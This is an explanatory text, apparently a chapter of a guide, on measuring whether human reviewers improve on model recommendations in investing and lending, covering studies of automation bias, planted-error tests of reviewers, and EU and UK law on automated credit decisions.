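Share prices vary so much that a good decision often loses money. Suppose the machine-parts company's shares are expected to beat the market by 3 percentage points over three months, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If returns follow a bell curve, the shares will lag the market 42% of the time, even though the forecast was right.

A manager's whole record takes years to become informative, as does a pilot of the fund's model. Suppose she makes 20 large purchases a year and 55% of them beat the market, compared with 50% for someone guessing. The standard error of her success rate after *n* purchases is about 0.5 ÷ √*n*, so her 5-point lead reaches two standard errors only after 400 purchases, or 20 years. A committee that buys three private companies a year and waits five years for each result would need far longer.

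In client advice, returns can be a misleading guide to whether a recommendation was suitable. A property fund may double in value and still have been unsuitable for a client who had to borrow to repair a roof because their money was tied up in the fund. A cautious fund that loses 4% in a bad year may have suited its owner well.

Firms should also track the recommendations that people reject. Suppose the model makes 100 recommendations over two years, and the manager approves 60 and rejects 40. Over the following three months, the approved ones beat the market by an average of 1.5 points, and the rejected ones beat it by 2.5. If the fund recorded only the approvals, her judgement would look good, and nobody would know that her choices might have made the results worse.

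The evidence is weak, however. With a standard deviation of 15 points for each share, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

15 × √(1/60 + 1/40) = 3.1 points

so a gap of 1 point could easily be chance. To be reasonably confident in a gap that small, the fund would need about 1,800 approved and 1,800 refused ideas, or 72 years of recommendations at this rate. Shares that rise and fall together would make it longer still.

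The record should state why the manager refused each idea. If she doubted the thesis, the later return is some evidence of her judgement. If the purchase would have broken the mandate, she had no choice, and the fund should leave the case out of her results. If she refused over liquidity, the fund should adjust the published return, because it could not have earned that return in practice. For the second £4 million of the machine-parts company, a simple calculation gives a missed gain of £120,000, or 3%. After allowing for slow trading and costs, the fund missed only £23,000.

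Some parts of a decision can be tested much sooner than its return. Each member of the investment committee could estimate what share of the software firm's contracts, by value, customers will renew within a year. The committee could compare those estimates with the real figure after 12 months, long before the fund sells its stake. An estimate of how many days a purchase will take can be tested within weeks.

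A colleague can also review a sample of approved and rejected proposals, without seeing later prices, and judge whether each one deserved approval on the evidence available at the time. The fund should choose someone who doesn't remember what happened to the shares. A language model is unsuitable if its training text covers the period after the decision.

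## How well human reviewers catch a model's errors

A firm that has a person review a model's recommendations before they reach customers relies on that person to notice when the model is wrong. In studies using volunteers, loan officers and lenders' records, some reviewers improved on the model's recommendations and others made them worse. Much of the difference depends on whether the reviewer knows something the model does not.

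*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A loan officer might approve an application because the screen shows a 6% risk, although the payslip in the file belongs to somebody else. It can also make reviewers stop looking for problems the machine hasn't flagged. If a credit memo mentions no missed rent, the officer may not check the bank statements for any.

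*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is sound. A reviewer with a strong aversion will catch many errors, but only by rejecting good recommendations as well, so a fair test of reviewers has to count both kinds of rejection.

### Reviewers with the same facts as the model

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 732 people online to predict whether borrowers would default. Each person assessed 40 LendingClub loans from 2015 whose outcomes the researchers knew. Participants saw the same seven facts that the model used, including the borrower's income, credit score and interest rate. They estimated the chance of default in steps of 10 percentage points and earned a bonus for accuracy.

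The researchers scored each estimate as

1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. An estimate of 20% scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if the borrower defaults. The table shows the average scores, and how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each arrangement closed.

| What participants saw | Average score | Share of the gap closed |
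|---|---|---|
| The loan only | 0.757 | 0% |
| The loan and the model's prediction, then the real outcome after each answer | 0.779 | 33% |
| The loan and the model's prediction together | 0.802 | 68% |
| The loan first, then the prediction after giving their own estimate | 0.813 | 82% |
| (Model alone) | 0.823 | 100% |

Of two other groups, one saw an explanation of the prediction and the other saw a form already filled in with it. Neither group did measurably better than people who saw only the prediction.

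The model's advice helped participants, but every group would have scored higher by copying it. People who have the same facts as a model can beat it only by weighing those facts better or by recognising when it has weighed them badly, and these participants could do neither reliably. In two of the groups, participants who felt more confident predicted less accurately, and those who saw the model perform better rated it as less accurate.

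Telling participants whether each loan had defaulted made them perform worse, apparently because they saw only yes-or-no outcomes. After the first one, many moved their estimates towards 0% or 100%. A lender that wants its reviewers to learn from results should probably report them in groups, for example by telling a reviewer that 6 of the 50 applicants she gave about a 10% chance of default defaulted.

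The participants were not loan officers, and most knew little about lending, so professionals might do better. But Green and Chen found the same pattern in earlier research. People usually predict better with an algorithm's advice than without it, but still do worse than the algorithm.

### Lenders who knew more than the model

The results look different when reviewers have their own information. In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) studied suppliers that let business customers pay after delivery, a form of lending called trade credit. The suppliers used a platform called Credit2B, whose model scored each customer and suggested a credit limit.

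According to an October 2019 draft by Costello and colleagues, the experiment covered 428 suppliers with nearly 500,000 customers between them. In December 2018 the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider that let them raise or lower the model's suggested limit to reflect what they knew about a customer. The other half kept the model's figure, although some could change it with a manager's permission. Neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

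Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the model's limits by 18% more than the others did. Over the next two months, their late payments fell by 13% more. They did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, which suggests their most useful knowledge was about customers the model had undervalued.

The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. For private companies that had accounts, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. The model probably had little data on the companies without accounts, while the suppliers dealt with them directly. Suppliers were also more likely to have written comments about the customers whose limits they changed most. In one comment, a supplier wrote that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms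 from the start.

When several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider led to more late payments. Their orders grew by 68% more than the other group's, so the suppliers may have accepted the late payments knowingly. A reviewer who departs from a model may therefore have a goal that the model does not measure. The invented lender's head of lending needs to know when this happens, because a loan officer who accepts extra risk to win a customer has not found an error in the scorecard.

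The experiment is limited as evidence about loans because it followed payments for only two months and trade credit usually carries no interest. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board. But *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company had people decide alone until 2020, used AI alone until mid-2023, and then brought loan officers back to decide on the AI system's recommendations. The officers added more profit when they used *soft information*, knowledge that is hard to record on a form, such as whether the owner's family would support the business. They added less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

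### Underwriters against an automated system

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriters with an automated system at a large US car-loan company. The company introduced the system in 2013 and kept its human underwriters working alongside it. Each application went at random to a human or the system. Slides Jansen and colleagues presented in 2021 give a total of about 2 million applications, which led to 140,000 loans.

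The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans. Their default rate was 6.8% lower, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. The machine also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest, which accounts for some of the extra profit. The underwriters were making their own decisions, so the experiment does not measure how well people review a recommendation.

The company required special permission and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower's loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters had to compete with other lenders for each loan, and could make a risky borrower a more attractive offer just below that cut-off. Among loans just below it, those that the machine approved were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than those that underwriters approved. The invented lender's validator could look for the same behaviour by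 counting the applications that land just inside a cut-off after a reviewer has corrected the form. If many move from 7.1% to 6.9% and few move the other way, the corrections need checking.

The underwriters did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans, but fell behind as loans became riskier and harder to predict. This weakens the case for sending hard cases to people, as the invented lender does with its referral band. It also seems to conflict with the trade-credit experiment, in which people helped most when little was known about the customer.

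The two results are consistent if difficulty alone is a poor reason to refer a case to a reviewer. A car buyer with a low credit score and heavy debts is hard to predict, but an underwriter looking at the same file may have nothing to add. A supplier who has spoken to a customer has new information. The lender should therefore give priority to uncertain cases in which a reviewer can learn something new, such as when an applicant's income is about to change. A second look at the same facts is unlikely to help if a case is uncertain only because borrowers of that kind are unpredictable.

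### Whether reviewers correct unfair advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants in the lending task had earlier played a game in which they received 100 units of money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. Each banking professional then chose between two applicants 12 times and earned the amount that one of the chosen applicants had repaid.

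The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group had no AI advice. The second had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the third from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

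Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Without AI, they tended to choose women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they preferred men. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italians, while the fair one did not remove bias by nationality. The warning evidently did not keep the advice from influencing people.

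Yet the participants did not follow the models closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The results suggest that people can reject much of a model's advice and still be influenced by its bias. If unfair advice changes only five decisions in every 100, no single file looks suspicious, but a lender that scores 8,000 applications a month will decide 400 of them differently.

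In interviews after the experiment, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. A lender cannot expect its loan officers to correct a discriminatory model's recommendations unless it has told them that this is part of their job.

People sometimes imitate a biased system closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five job candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral or biased suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little else to go on, which may explain the close imitation. Lending reviewers are in much the same position when an application is a close call.

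Human discretion can also introduce bias that the system did not have. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, looked for this in US mortgages. Lenders usually run applications through government-backed software that recommends approval or refusal without considering race, but the lender makes the final decision. The 2024 version of the paper by Bhutta and colleagues covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019:

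| Comparison of Black and white applicants | Gap in refusal rates |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 percentage points |
| Applicants with the same software recommendation | 4.3 points |
| Applicants also alike in credit score, debts, income and other recorded facts | 2 points |

The remaining 2-point gap appeared in both kinds of override. Lenders were more likely to refuse Black applicants whom the software had approved, and more likely to approve white applicants whom it had not.

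Part of the gap probably reflects facts missing from the data, such as savings. The software is not given applicants' race, but it also recommended approval slightly less often for Black applicants who looked the same on the recorded facts. The gap was close to zero at the least strict lenders and larger at stricter ones, as would be expected if stricter lenders applied tougher standards to those missing facts. Bhutta and colleagues therefore conclude that the 2-point gap overstates the role of unequal treatment. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points.

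### What helps reviewers judge better

In Green and Chen's experiment, people did best when they gave their own estimate before seeing the model's. This reduces *anchoring*, in which the first number a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. But three-quarters of the total improvement was already present in the participants' first estimates, made before they saw any advice on the loan in question. Those estimates scored 0.799 on average, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the model. The participants seem to have learned to judge new loans by comparing their own estimates with the model's on earlier ones.

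Judging first also reduced racial bias in a parallel experiment, in which Green and Chen asked 1,156 people to assess defendants awaiting trial. When the model predicted a higher risk than people usually did, participants who saw the prediction straight away gave it 50% of the weight for Black defendants and 12% for white ones. Among those who judged first, the gap was 7 percentage points instead of 38.

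ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI system's recommendations. The results may differ from those of the Joint Research Centre's experiment because Lu's officers were asked to evaluate the advice critically, whereas Gaudeul's participants learned only that it might be biased.

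Reviewers may also decide better with a less precise score. In a 2025 experiment with loan specialists, Hoong tested *coarsened* scores, which replace an exact risk with a broad category. For example, the invented lender's reviewers might see "above 10%" instead of "11.6%". The specialists made better decisions with the coarsened score than with the exact score or the application alone. A possible reason is that people read too much into small differences between exact scores, and a category prevents this while leaving them room to use what they know. The specialists also differed greatly in how they decided, so a display that suits one may not suit another. The lender should try both displays on its own staff before choosing.

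Incentives can undo these improvements. If the lender pays reviewers by the number of files they close, the quickest way to earn more is to accept every recommendation. If it disciplines them when loans they approved against the model's advice default, but never when loans the model recommended do, accepting is also the safest choice. A fairer measure would compare each reviewer's results with the model's on similar cases, regardless of which made the decision.

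### How people lose the ability to oversee

Reviewers who are good at their job when a system is introduced may get worse at it over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that using AI agents weakens the skills people need to supervise them. They draw on decades of research into automation and on recent studies of people who work with language models.

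An agent can produce text faster than a person can read it, and its user has to follow what it is doing and approve actions while pursuing a goal. Repeated approval requests lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. People under heavy mental load also fall back on rules of thumb. Some treat fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers have assumed that an agent would do what its plan said. A loan officer could likewise assume that a credit memo is accurate because it is well written and cites a document for every figure.

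Skill loss takes longer to appear. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. After two years of checking AI-written memos, an analyst with the formal authority to reject them may have become slow at working out a company's cash flow from its accounts. A new analyst with the same authority may never have learned how.

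Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often use people's responses to train the next version of a system. If tired reviewers approve faulty work, their approvals can train the system to treat faulty work as good.

The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from programming and writing, so it does not establish how quickly loan officers or fund managers lose their skills. Its proposed remedies are cheap enough to try anyway. They include deliberate pauses before important steps, training staff to recognise fatigue, rotating people between tasks and keeping up their expertise. The invented lender could have each reviewer decide 20 past applications a month without AI help. This would give them practice and show over time whether their unaided judgement was getting worse.

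### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The invented lender can find out how well its own reviewers catch errors by planting wrong recommendations in their normal work, much as the validator plants errors to test the memo writer. The lender cannot learn this from published experiments.

The validator builds 300 test files from past applications, with names and other personal details changed. In 60 of them, the validator introduces an error that should change the decision. The other 240 have sound recommendations, so the test can distinguish reviewers who spot errors from those who reject everything. The lender spreads the files over three months because a burst of errors in a single week would make the reviewers unusually alert. If its four reviewers handle 4,000 applications a month, the test files make up 2.5% of their work and the files with planted errors only 0.5%.

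Staff should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which files are tests. The system must stop test decisions from triggering offers or entering the lender's accounts. A catch should count only if the reviewer identifies the fault, since they might refuse the same application for an unrelated reason.

Suppose the reviewers catch 45 of the 60 errors, or 75%. The standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60) = 5.6 percentage points

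and doubling it gives a margin of about 11 points. The true rate is therefore probably between 64% and 86%. The margin would be wider if one or two reviewers made most of the mistakes. To halve it, the lender would need four times as many planted errors.

An average can also hide a serious weakness:

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Income on the form differs from the payslip | 19 of 20 |
| A debt on the bank statement is missing from the memo | 16 of 20 |
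| The model's main reason does not apply to this person | 10 of 20 |

If 60% of the errors in live recommendations are of the last kind and the rest are split evenly between the other two, the reviewers catch about 65% of live errors, not 75%. The lender should choose its planted errors from real errors it has found, or at least weight the results to match the mix of real errors.

The results are more useful for judging the review process than for judging individual reviewers. Each of the four reviewers sees only 15 planted errors. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors on average would catch nine or fewer about 15% of the time, so a single low score is weak evidence of carelessness. If managers punish low scores, reviewers will also start to reject anything that looks odd.

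Suppose the reviewers wrongly change 24 of the 240 sound recommendations, or 10%. Because most live recommendations are sound, even this rate can produce more wrong changes than corrections. Among 1,000 approvals of which 2% are wrong, reviewers with a 75% catch rate would catch 15 of the 20 errors and wrongly refuse 98 of the 980 good loans, so only 13% of their changes would correct an error.

If every wrongly approved loan would have defaulted and every other loan would have been repaid, the lender saves £135,000 by catching 15 defaults and loses £98,000 in profit on the good loans it rejects. The 1,000 reviews cost £60 each, or £60,000 in total, leaving the lender £23,000 worse off than with no review. If 5% of the approvals were wrong, the same reviewers would leave it about £182,000 better off. With the test results, the lender can use measured skill levels in the referral formula instead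 of assumed ones.

The lender can also use planted errors to compare two ways of working. It might show reviewers the recommendation immediately in half of the test files, and only after they have formed a provisional view in the other half. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors in the first half and 75% in the second, the two rates would be only 1.8 standard errors apart with 60 errors in each half. With 120 in each, they would be 2.5 standard errors apart, which is fairly good evidence that judging first helps.

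The invented fund has even more reason to run such tests, because it would take decades of returns to tell whether a manager's judgement adds anything. It could plant errors in her proposals, such as a share price not adjusted for a split or a research note that uses last year's profit, and block any resulting order before it reaches the market. A manager who makes 20 large purchases a year sees too few proposals to hide 60 faults among them, so the fund could instead give her invented proposals to assess in an afternoon. She will be more careful than usual, though, if she knows it is a test.

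Planted errors can be used to measure how people handle known faults, but not what they add to ordinary recommendations. An advice firm could measure that by copying the method in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025). Working with a large European savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues set up a comparison of how customers were affected by investment advice produced by AI alone and by AI and a human together.

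### Why a low override rate proves little

A low override rate can come from a good model or from reviewers who give the "nominal click" that the OCC warns about. The rate alone cannot separate the two, because it combines three things:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of sound recommendations that they change by mistake. Two very different teams can produce the same result:

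| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (*e*) | 2% | 10% |
| Share of errors caught (*c*) | 90% | 20% |
| Sound recommendations changed (*f*) | 0.2% | 0% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors that get through, per 1,000 cases | 2 | 80 |

A planted-error test provides estimates of *c* and *f*, so the lender can rearrange the formula to estimate how often the live model is wrong:

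*e* = (override rate − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

If reviewers catch 75% of the model's errors and override 10% of its sound recommendations and 11.3% of all its recommendations, the model is wrong about 2% of the time. But if they override only 8% of sound recommendations, a difference the test could easily have missed, the estimate rises to almost 5%.

A more direct check is to have a second person assess 200 recommendations that reviewers accepted, using the original documents and without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's decision. If that person caught every remaining error, they would find about 16 from Team B and probably none from Team A.

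## When human review counts in law

When a reviewer accepts every AI recommendation, EU and British law may treat the decisions as automated even though a person approved them. Applicants then have extra rights, and in the EU the lender also needs a specific legal ground for such decisions. In the United States, a lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons whether or not a person took part in the decision.

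| Law | Applies from | Does a real human review change the lender's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | 1970s | No. The lender must give reasons either way |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Yes. The article covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | 5 February 2026 | Yes. They cover only decisions without "meaningful human involvement" |
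| EU Consumer Credit Directive | 20 November 2026 | No. Its rights apply whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | No. AI credit scoring needs human oversight in any case |

These laws protect the people a decision is about, so they matter much more to the hypothetical lender than to the fund, whose manager decides which companies' shares to buy.

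### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

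The leading case on credit scores is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) that lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*, after the German credit bureau involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

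The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that somebody will repay. The German court handling the dispute had found that banks refused almost every consumer loan application when this score was too low. The CJEU concluded that a credit bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

Part of the reasoning was that applicants would get no explanation of their score if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

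The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. A lender therefore has to identify a valid exception before it automates decisions.

### Three ways to refuse the same applicant

Suppose the invented lender operates in the EU, and its own model gives an applicant a 16% probability of default, which is above the 13% cut-off for refusal.

In the first version of the process, software emails a refusal within a minute. Article 22 clearly applies, so the lender needs one of its exceptions. The lender also needs one for automatic approvals, because a loan contract has legal effects, though people who get the loan they wanted have less reason to complain.

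In the second version, a case reviewer sees "16%: refuse", clicks to confirm and moves on five seconds later. Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If a person routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result, the decision is still automated. Züger and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA ruling in the same way.

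The ruling supports this only indirectly. It concerned a score that one company sold to another, and the court relied partly on the gap in protection that this created. A lender that built its own model can explain how it works. Even so, the wording of Article 22 and the regulators' guidelines suggest that a five-second click leaves the decision automated, and the lender should plan on that basis.

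In the third version, the reviewer reads the bank statements and any letters from the applicant, and is free to approve the loan. If she refuses it, the lender's decision is not based solely on automated processing, even though she agreed with the model.

The credit bureau's score can still be a separate automated decision. If the lender's reviewers refuse nearly everyone whose bureau score is below a certain level, that score may play what the court called a "determining role". The bureau would then have its own duties under Article 22, even if the reviewers worked carefully.

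The court did not set a percentage at which a lender "draws strongly" on a score. If reviewers refuse 97 of every 100 people with low scores, this resembles the SCHUFA case, but they may also agree with the scores because the scores are good. The lender therefore needs evidence of how the reviewers work, such as which documents they opened, how long they spent and how many planted errors they caught.

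### When automation is necessary for a contract

An Austrian decision of 25 September 2025 shows that a regulator can reach different conclusions about a credit score and the company that uses it. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, an intermediary applied to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft on a customer's behalf at 13:25. The supplier sent a welcome message at 13:29 and a refusal at 13:30. It had relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870, which put the customer's chance of default within a year at 3.53%. After the customer complained, the agency recalculated the chance as 1.98%, with no obvious change in the underlying data.

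KSV1870 had described its scores as "merely recommendations", but the Austrian data protection authority applied the SCHUFA ruling and found that the agency had made unlawful automated decisions, because no exception covered them. The authority did accept that the supplier's automation was necessary for its contracts. The supplier received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month, and argued that spending 30 minutes checking each one by hand would take about 18 full-time employees. The supplier still had to explain its decisions and offer human review.

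The invented lender, with 10,000 applications a month, could try the same argument. But it could have people review only the applications that the model would refuse. If there are 2,100 of these a month and each takes 20 minutes, the lender needs

2,100 × 20 ÷ 60 = 700 hours

or five reviewers with 140 hours each. A lender that already employs reviewers for its referral band would find it hard to argue that five more make automation necessary. It might do better to argue that applicants expect an answer within minutes, but this is a stronger reason to automate approvals than refusals.

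Choosing the wrong exception can lead to a large fine. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, describes the largest recent case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had not told drivers enough about the process. The case covered incidents from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has appealed.

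### What the applicant must be able to understand

People subject to an automated decision also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. In 2025, the CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not explain the refusal.

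The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not readily understand it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell applicants how far different data would have changed the result.

The invented lender might tell the applicant, "You missed three payments last year. If you had missed one, our model would have estimated your risk at 12% instead of 16%, and a case reviewer would have considered your application." To write this, the lender has to rerun the same version of the model with one fact changed. If it has since retrained the model and kept no copy of the old version, it can explain only how the new one would treat her.

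Lenders and credit bureaus often worry that explanations will reveal trade secrets. The court held that a company with this concern must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A country can't have a general rule that trade secrets take priority.

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining automated credit card refusals. According to the authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's software had refused cards to several customers with good credit, and the company did not give them enough information when they asked why. The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process.

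The authority criticised the explanations in its statement but did not say that the automation itself was unlawful. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports that the Berlin authority had earlier fined an unnamed bank €300,000, also for a lack of transparency about a refused credit card. So a lender with a valid exception can still break the law if its staff can't explain a refusal. Refusal of an applicant with good credit is a useful warning sign, and the lender could have a reviewer check every such case before the letter goes out.

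### The new right in EU consumer credit

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) removes much of the legal difference between automated and reviewed decisions. Article 18 gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of their personal data. The lender therefore can't avoid this duty by showing that a person made the final decision. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but generally not mortgages. EU countries must apply their national versions from 20 November 2026.

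Human intervention under the directive has three parts. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can give the lender their view, and they can ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the consumer about any automated processing, the right to a human assessment and how to contest the result.

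The applicant would have this right in all three versions of the invented lender's process, because a model calculated the 16%. The woman on parental leave could send in her employer's letter after a refusal, even if the form had no field for it. The directive doesn't require a different person to carry out the review when a case reviewer has already refused the loan. The lender should use one anyway, since the first reviewer may want to defend the original decision.

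The workload should be manageable. If the lender refuses 4,000 of its 10,000 monthly applicants and 5% of them ask for a review, it has 200 reviews to do. At 20 minutes each, they take about 67 hours, or half of one reviewer's month. If many of those reviews reverse the decision, the lender should also look for a fault in the model or the form.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scorecard is both provider and deployer.

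Article 14 concerns the system's design. The provider must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely, for instance with a stop button

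Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Banks can meet some of the monitoring and logging duties through the governance and records that financial law already requires.

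Neither the AI Act's article on human oversight nor Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person to approve every loan. A manager who watches approval rates and can halt the scorecard might provide enough oversight under the AI Act, but the scorecard's automatic refusals would still need an exception under Article 22. A lender therefore has to check the two laws separately.

The AI Act is also narrower than the GDPR in one respect, because its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules people have written. This could exclude some of the traffic-light systems at German banks. It is less clear whether the Act covers a simple logistic regression. The GDPR applies to automated processing of personal data whether or not the software counts as AI, so a bank gains little by arguing that its scorecard is too simple for the AI Act.

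The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses. The delay does not affect Article 22 or the Consumer Credit Directive. A bank that buys a model in the meantime should still ask for the features in Article 14, because adding a proper override or stop function later may mean rebuilding the system.

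### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data protection and privacy* part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

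A British lender can therefore refuse loans automatically without having to show that automation is necessary for a contract. Tighter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The lender also needs an ordinary legal basis for using the applicant's data and must provide the safeguards described below.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the test in March. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making) says that the person involved should:

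- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The person should meet these criteria for every decision before it takes effect, and the firm should keep a record of what they did. Occasional spot checks are useful for finding errors, but they don't change the legal status of the cases that nobody read. If the invented lender automatically refuses 2,100 people a month and a reviewer checks a random 50 before the letters go out, the other 2,050 refusals are still automated.

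Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement. This rules out the broad sense of "human-in-the-loop", under which a bank's automatic approvals could qualify because managers had set the rules. A lender also cannot argue that its scorecard only carries out a policy set by people. The ICO accepts that some simple rules, such as which payment cards a shop takes, involve no separate decision by the system, but a scorecard evaluates a person's income and payment history. The ICO also gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.

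One-click approval would fail the test because the reviewer doesn't consider the data behind the recommendation. The ICO already took a similar position in 2019. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes the ICO's warning about reviewers who routinely agree with a system without being able to show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

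If a decision is automated, the lender must tell the applicant, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes *involvement*, which happens before a decision, from *intervention*, a review that the applicant can request afterwards. Whoever carries out that review needs real authority to change the result. A refused loan applicant might need to know which data the system used, the period they covered and the risk factors it found. The lender has one month to act on a request, or up to three if the request is complex.

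A lender that claims meaningful human involvement has no duty to offer these safeguards. That gives it a reason to describe weak reviews as meaningful, and an applicant whose reviewer barely looked at the file could end up with fewer rights than someone refused by software. The invented lender should offer the safeguards to everyone it refuses. Almost all the added cost would come from handling more requests for review, and the lender would no longer have to sort refusals into human and automated ones before notifying applicants.

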